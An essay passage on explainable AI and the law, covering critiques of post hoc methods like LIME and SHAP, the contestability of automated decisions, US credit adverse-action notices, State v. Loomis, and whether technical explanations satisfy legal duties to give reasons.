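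Lipton also denied that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A tree with thousands of branches may be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights in a linear model can also mislead. For example, vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model includes features such as old age, since the people most at risk may be the ones who get vaccinated.

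This objection applies to the readmission model, which had 3,956 features and 4,456 terms, far too many to read. Caruana and colleagues therefore sorted the terms by how much each added to a particular patient's risk and looked at the top six. For one patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the first four were counts of earlier hospital stays. This is a good answer to Lipton for single predictions, because the contributions are the actual numbers the model adds up, not approximations. But a dangerous term that affects few patients could easily go unread among the other 4,450, so the safety argument from the asthma case is much stronger for a model with 56 graphs.

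Lipton was less hostile to post hoc explanations than the paper's title suggests, because people also explain their own decisions after the fact. But it is difficult to prove that such an explanation is correct "and not merely appeasing".

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, examined this problem in methods that approximate a complicated model with a simple one. The best known is LIME, which makes many small variations of a case, records what the model does with each, and fits a straight-line formula to the results. Mittelstadt and colleagues compared such formulas to Newtonian physics, which serves engineers well because they know when it stops working. An applicant who receives a LIME explanation lacks that knowledge and may be misled. They recommended explanations that answer a person's own questions, particularly why one result occurred rather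 than another. In the same year, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin went further, calling for high-stakes decisions to use readable models instead of opaque ones explained post hoc.

### What the popular methods can show

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives Lipton's doubts a mathematical form. The paper considers someone who knows only what general kind of model a lender uses. Learning one applicant's result rules out every model that would have given a different one. An explanation may rule out more. The paper calls an explanation informative if the remaining models are, as a group, less complex than before, meaning less able to fit random noise.

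By this standard, several popular methods fail on complicated models. SHAP, a widely used method that relies on the Shapley value, as Datta's does, is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function. Both become informative only if the recipient also knows that the model is simple in some way, for example that the tree is shallow or that small changes in the input cannot cause large changes in the score. Alternatively, a developer could guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the applicant.

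Günther and colleagues conclude that current methods give no tangible information about opaque models, which is too strong a claim for counterfactuals. An applicant who learns that an income of €45,000 would have been enough knows something true and possibly useful. But they cannot infer that €50,000 would also have been enough, since a complicated model might refuse people at that income. In the simple lending rule above, more income always helps, but the applicant can rely on this only if the lender tells them.

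Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask whether explanations help people show that a decision was wrong, rather than get a better result next time. They consider the most favourable case, in which a loan applicant has a correct intuition and the explanation conflicts with it. For instance, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances, which seems absurd. They prove that such a conflict shows only that the model makes a mistake somewhere among cases like the applicant's, so the applicant's own refusal may still be right. The same holds for counterfactuals and for *anchors*, which are sets of conditions that almost always fix the decision for similar cases. In a footnote, they reject a method based on Shapley values as weaker still, because it relies on imaginary people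 very unlike the applicant.

They propose three kinds of evidence that could overturn a decision:

- **Disagreement among equally good models.** Training involves arbitrary choices, so a lender could have ended up with many other models that fit its data just as well. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, then a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about them, whichever answer is correct.
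- **Wrong data.** If the missed payment belongs to someone else, the applicant's true score is 8. To find such errors, people need to see their data and try other values in the model.
- **Relevant facts that the model ignores.** A student whom a program accuses of cheating could produce earlier drafts of the essay.

The second proposal is close to what Wachter and colleagues wanted, since a person who can try other values in the model can find their own counterfactuals. A counterfactual about the missed payment shows the applicant which record to check, though it doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) likewise treats the usefulness of counterfactuals for contesting decisions as a matter of degree. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) makes the harsher argument that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is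 challenging an approximation and not the model. That criticism is fair for LIME, but anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the altered case.

### Explanations from an opponent

All of this assumes that the lender wants to explain its decision honestly. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this assumption is usually false where the law requires an explanation. Engineers debugging their own model want an accurate explanation, but a bank that expects an applicant to dispute a refusal would rather give one that is hard to dispute.

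A company can influence how a decision is explained without lying, because it can choose the method, its settings and the population used for comparison, and nobody outside would notice. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods, including LIME and two versions of SHAP, to one model's prediction about one person and got four different explanations. One version of SHAP gave the first of the twelve features a large role, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth highest. They argue that a complicated model has no single true explanation against which to check these results.

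The lending rule shows how easy this is. A lender with unreliable payment records could truthfully tell the applicant only that an income of €45,000 would have been enough, which gives them no reason to check the record of the missed payment. The lender could also raise the influence of income from 0.25 to 0.5, the same as that of the missed payment, by drawing its random incomes from a group in which half earn €40,000 and half earn €50,000.

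Ulrike von Luxburg, a computer scientist who worked on both this study and the 2025 proof, saw some hope for better guarantees in a mathematical analysis of Shapley-based methods, according to the abstract of the online NYU talk *Explainability and Regulation* (von Luxburg, 2023). The later proof gives guarantees of a sort, but only for models that are already fairly simple. Bordt and colleagues concluded that a society unwilling to give companies this much discretion would have to ban opaque models for such decisions and require readable or otherwise constrained ones. The pneumonia study suggests that this might reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for data like hospital records.

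A language model can give reasons for its decisions in plain sentences, which makes it harder to notice that those reasons may be wrong. If a lender asks a model why it recommended refusing a loan, the reply is another output, not a record of the calculation behind the recommendation. In Lipton's terms, it is a post hoc explanation, and its fluency is not evidence that it is correct. Datta's approach suggests a partial test. If the model cites a missed payment, the lender can remove the payment from the file, ask again several times, and see whether the recommendation changes. Even if it does, income or another feature the model didn't mention may have mattered just as much.

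## Whether explaining a model gives the reasons the law wants

A lender can describe exactly how its model reached a refusal without arguing that the refusal was right. Strandburg, the conference's organiser, treats the description and the argument as two kinds of explanation in the slides *Decisionmaking, Machine Learning and the Value of Explanation*. The slides are undated, but a recording of a talk with the same title went online in January 2017, three months before the conference.

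### Why law asks for reasons

A *descriptive explanation* is an account of how the decision-maker reached the outcome. People can attack it by showing that the facts were wrong, the logic was faulty or the account isn't credible. A *justification* is an argument that the outcome is right, and people can also attack it by disputing the values behind it. In Strandburg's view, applying a settled rule to the facts requires only a description, whereas working out what an unclear rule means requires both. For example, telling an applicant that a missed payment lowered their score by three points is a description, while a justification would have to defend counting missed payments at all.

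Strandburg lists five purposes of requiring reasons. The first is accuracy, because people who have to write out their reasoning notice mistakes in it, and others can dispute it. The second is fairness. A biased official may lie, but an invented reason is often unconvincing, and a reviewer may overturn the decision. Reasons also make institutions more legitimate in people's eyes, help people comply with the law, and respect their dignity by treating them as citizens, not merely subjects.

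Strandburg admits that none of this always works. A procedure that looks fair can even make people complacent about an unjust result, though she thinks giving reasons is hard to misuse in this way. That seems optimistic for automated decisions, because a lender has so much freedom to choose among accurate explanations.

The law does not require juries to explain their verdicts or legislatures to explain their statutes. Strandburg attributes this to the fact that jurors are the defendant's peers and voters elect legislators. A company's model has neither kind of authority, so the case for requiring reasons for its decisions is stronger.

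In *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, Strandburg (2019) applies the distinction to public agencies. A US agency making a regulation normally publishes a draft with its reasons, considers the public's comments and keeps a record that a court can review. Strandburg proposes similar duties for an agency that uses an inscrutable model. To describe its rule, the agency would publish what the model predicts, which features it uses and how officials should combine its output with other information. To justify the rule, it would record where the training data came from and how well the model performed in tests.

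People can use this information without following the model's calculations. For example, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know the risk of a serious crime, but the available data may record arrests for any crime. A civil rights group can object to that substitution without knowing anything else about the model.

Kiel Brennan-Marquez, who spoke on the policing panel, made a related argument about police searches in "Plausible Cause" (2017). US police generally need "probable cause" for a search, and Brennan-Marquez argued that they need an intelligible account of why the facts suggest wrongdoing, as well as good odds of being right. If a program picked out houses containing drugs and was right nine times out of ten, but nobody knew what it was responding to, a judge could not tell whether the grounds for the search were acceptable. Requiring such an account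 could lead to more searches of innocent people's homes, because officers who can tell a plausible story may be wrong more often than the program.

### What a refused borrower learns

In his slides *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, dated 21 March 2017, Selbst divided explanations into three layers: *what* happened in one case, *how* the system makes decisions, and *why* its designers made it that way. Someone who knows how a system decides can work out each result, as Selbst and Powles also argued, and can see what to ask about the design. But the reasons for the design have to come from outside the model.

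US credit law is a good test because it has required explanations since 1974. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an applicant must give specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, these must be the principal reasons for the refusal, and the lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The regulation includes a sample form listing 24 reasons, and most lenders keep to these because using the form properly protects them legally.

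The applicant in the previous section scored 5 when they needed 8. A notice that used the form's wording might read:

> We cannot approve your application. Principal reasons: delinquent past or present credit obligations with others; income insufficient for amount of credit requested; length of residence.

| Layer | What the applicant might want to know | In the notice? |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | Their missed payment, income and time at their address counted against them | Yes |
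| How the system decides | A missed payment costs 3 points, €10,000 of income adds 2, a year at the address adds 1, and the lender approves anyone with 8 | No |
| Why it works that way | Why the lender counts years at an address, and whether it designed the score to avoid defaults or to maximise profit | No |

The notice is still lawful. According to the official commentary on Regulation B, which Selbst and Barocas quote, a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant".

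The reason given for a refusal can mislead people. Selbst and Barocas cite a real scoring system that the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described in 1980. It gave applicants 39 points if they had lived at their address for less than six months, 30 points for the next year or so, and 27 points from a year and a half to almost three and a half years. They did not get 39 points again until they had lived there for seven and a half years. Someone refused for "length of residence" after one year might sensibly wait another year before reapplying, and would then score three points lower.

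A notice is also a poor way to detect discrimination. It explains only one person's result, so it cannot show that a lender refuses one racial group more often than another. A lender that deliberately uses a substitute for race can truthfully give that substitute as its reason.

The requirement may have done more good through its effect on the models. Lenders commonly design credit scores so that an increase in a feature always moves the score in the same direction, partly because this makes the required reasons easier to generate automatically. Selbst and Barocas think the law is probably why credit models had stayed fairly simple. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, warns in its White Paper 116 that scores based on hundreds of interacting variables could disrupt the traditional practice of giving reasons.

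In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not avoid giving specific reasons by saying that a model was too complex to explain. It withdrew that guidance on 12 May 2025, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The duty to give specific reasons still applied in 2026 because the Act had not changed, but applicants no longer had a clear statement to point to.

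US law gives no general right to an explanation. From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require explanations of consequential decisions. New York City requires bias audits and notice for automated hiring tools. The right the CJEU recognised in 2025 goes further than the US notice because it covers how a company applied its procedure to a person's data, but it does not clearly cover why the company designed the procedure as it did.

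### From intuition to documentation

Selbst and Barocas focus on that missing layer in their 2018 article. They first distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones. Describing a model's rules can make an inscrutable model understandable, but it does not help with a nonintuitive one, because people can already follow its rules.

Selbst and Barocas argue that when people are given an explanation of a model, they judge the model's rule by intuition, usually without noticing. In a well-known example, researchers used LIME to examine a program that distinguished wolves from huskies, and found that it relied on snow in the background. Most people see at once that this is a mistake, and that it probably arose because photographers find wolves in snowy places. But while writing their article, Selbst and Barocas disagreed about which animal had been in the snow, and realised that the opposite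 story would have convinced them equally well.

Intuition works for obvious mistakes such as the snow or the asthma rule, but it gives little guidance when a pattern is strange and may be real. If the pneumonia model had relied on skin cancer instead of asthma, a doctor would not have known whether to delete the rule. The law professor Pauline Kim discussed a real finding that employees who had installed a browser that didn't come with their computer stayed longer in their jobs. Kim would prohibit a model that relies on such a pattern if the model disadvantages a protected group and nobody can give a substantive reason for the pattern. Selbst and Barocas object that there may be a reason nobody has thought of yet, and that a ban could block models that reduce discrimination.

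They propose that developers document how they built the model, including their goals, the alternatives they rejected, and the limits of money or data they faced. In a hypothetical lawsuit, a lender uses social media data and rejects a disproportionate share of Black applicants. When asked why the data matter, its engineer can say only that they predict default. But the lender's records might show that the team tested the model without these data and found a larger racial disparity. A court could consider that, whereas under Kim's rule the lender would already have lost.

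The records could be public, like the environmental impact statements that US law has required since 1970, or remain private until a lawsuit or an inspection. The GDPR already requires private impact assessments for high-risk uses of personal data.

The argument for documentation is strongest when a system's purpose is the problem. A predatory lender could use an accurate model of default to find vulnerable borrowers and charge them more than their risk justifies. Nothing inside the model would look wrong, but records of the lender's aims might expose the practice.

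Documentation is less useful for catching mistakes the developers never noticed. Strandburg points out that the experts on the pneumonia project could have foreseen the problem with asthma but did not. No one could have learned of it from their records. A company that expects to be sued also has a reason to write flattering records. Selbst and Barocas accept that documentation should accompany explanations of the model, and that some models will remain hard to judge even with both.

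### A secret score at sentencing

In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could consider a risk score that outsiders could not fully examine. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after prosecutors connected him with a drive-by shooting. His sentencing report included high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge their accuracy because the company that developed COMPAS kept its method secret.

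The court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information behind his scores, which came from public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But it barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or treating them as the deciding factor, and it required judges to give independent reasons for the sentence.

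The court also required sentencing reports that contain the scores to include warnings for judges. These must state that the company keeps its method secret, that the scores rest on data about groups, and that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population. They must also state that some studies had questioned whether the program disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk, and that such tools need continual monitoring and updating.

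In Strandburg's terms, the court required a justification of the sentence but not a full description of how the program produced the score. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, likewise reads the case as allowing secrecy when the decision has a separate rationale. A separate rationale protects a defendant only if the judge can disregard the score.

Strandburg's 2019 essay gives a reason to doubt that. An official who cannot see what a tool has taken into account cannot tell when to depart from it. A judge who increases a sentence because of earlier arrests, for example, may not know how heavily the score already counts them. The judge knows from the warnings to be careful, but not whether this defendant's score is too high or too low.

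### Other remedies

Some scholars think explanations are the wrong remedy. In "Trust But Verify" (2017), Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll argued that software can be made accountable without full disclosure. They drew on a technique from earlier work by Kroll and others. Before taking applications, a lender publishes a *cryptographic commitment*, which hides its decision rule but would reveal any later change to it. After each decision, the lender supplies a mathematical proof that the committed rule, applied to the applicant's data, gives the announced result. The applicant or an auditor can check the proof without seeing the rule.

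Such a proof would stop a lender from secretly using a harsher rule for some applicants, and it would protect trade secrets. Strandburg replied that these methods do not ensure that the rule reflects the law correctly or that the data are correct. If a missed payment on an applicant's record belonged to someone else, the proof would still be valid. In Loomis's case, a proof could have shown that the company used its usual formula, but not whether the formula was a suitable basis for sentencing.

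Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in "Slave to the Algorithm?" (2017) that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people need, and later wrote of a "right to better decisions". They doubted that individuals had the time and expertise to hold companies to account, and saw more promise in the GDPR's other tools, including its impact assessments. A regulator with data on thousands of applicants can find discrimination that no single applicant could see. But it is unlikely to notice one wrong entry in one person's file, so the applicant still needs to know what counted against them.

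Another objection is that people are opaque too, as Lipton's discussion of human explanations suggests. Strandburg answers that law requires reasons "precisely because human decisionmakers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". The duty to give reasons works without requiring an accurate record of a judge's thoughts, because judges examine their own reasoning as they write and a higher court can reject what they write.

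This is a good answer to the charge of a double standard, but requiring an explanation works differently with a machine. Having to explain a model can make its developers choose its data and purpose more carefully, but an explanation that a program generates after the decision has no such effect on the model itself. Strandburg adds that agencies often buy their tools from companies under confidentiality agreements, which weaken even the effect on developers.

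### Whether technical explanations meet legal requirements

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues compared explanation methods with the requirements of European and some German law on data protection, product safety and liability, and fiduciary duties (the duties of people who act on behalf of others). They found that each field needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully meet any field's needs. The main weaknesses are that an explanation may not match what the model did, and that people cannot tell how far to trust the explanation.

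Even a correct explanation may be of little use to lawyers. For *The explanation dialogues* (2025), researchers showed technical explanations to legal experts and asked what they would expect under the GDPR. The explanations were hard to understand and lacked information.

Górski concludes that the law should require a justification as well as a technical explanation. He compares a bank that relies on a credit score to a court that hears an expert witness. Under Polish law, the expert's opinion does not bind the court, and the court cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that an expert decided the matter. A bank that refuses credit should similarly set out the facts, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them to the refusal. Górski believes that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive already supports this view, because it entitles applicants to learn the significance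 and effects of the automated processing as well as its logic.

Bordt and colleagues reported a broad consensus that the GDPR requires automated decisions to be justifiable, but in 2025 the CJEU required something closer to a description than a justification. Górski's evidence against technical explanations comes largely from lawyers and other people who struggled with the raw output of tools such as LIME and SHAP, so it does not show that applicants would struggle with a plain sentence about how much more income they needed.

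Górski suggests that a language model could help write the justifications, with logical rules to guard against false statements. Like other reasons language models give, these justifications might not match how the credit model's output led to the refusal. US credit notices are brief, but the law is stricter on this point because lenders must give their actual reasons. A lender whose model uses education as a substitute for income must tell a refused applicant if education counted against them.
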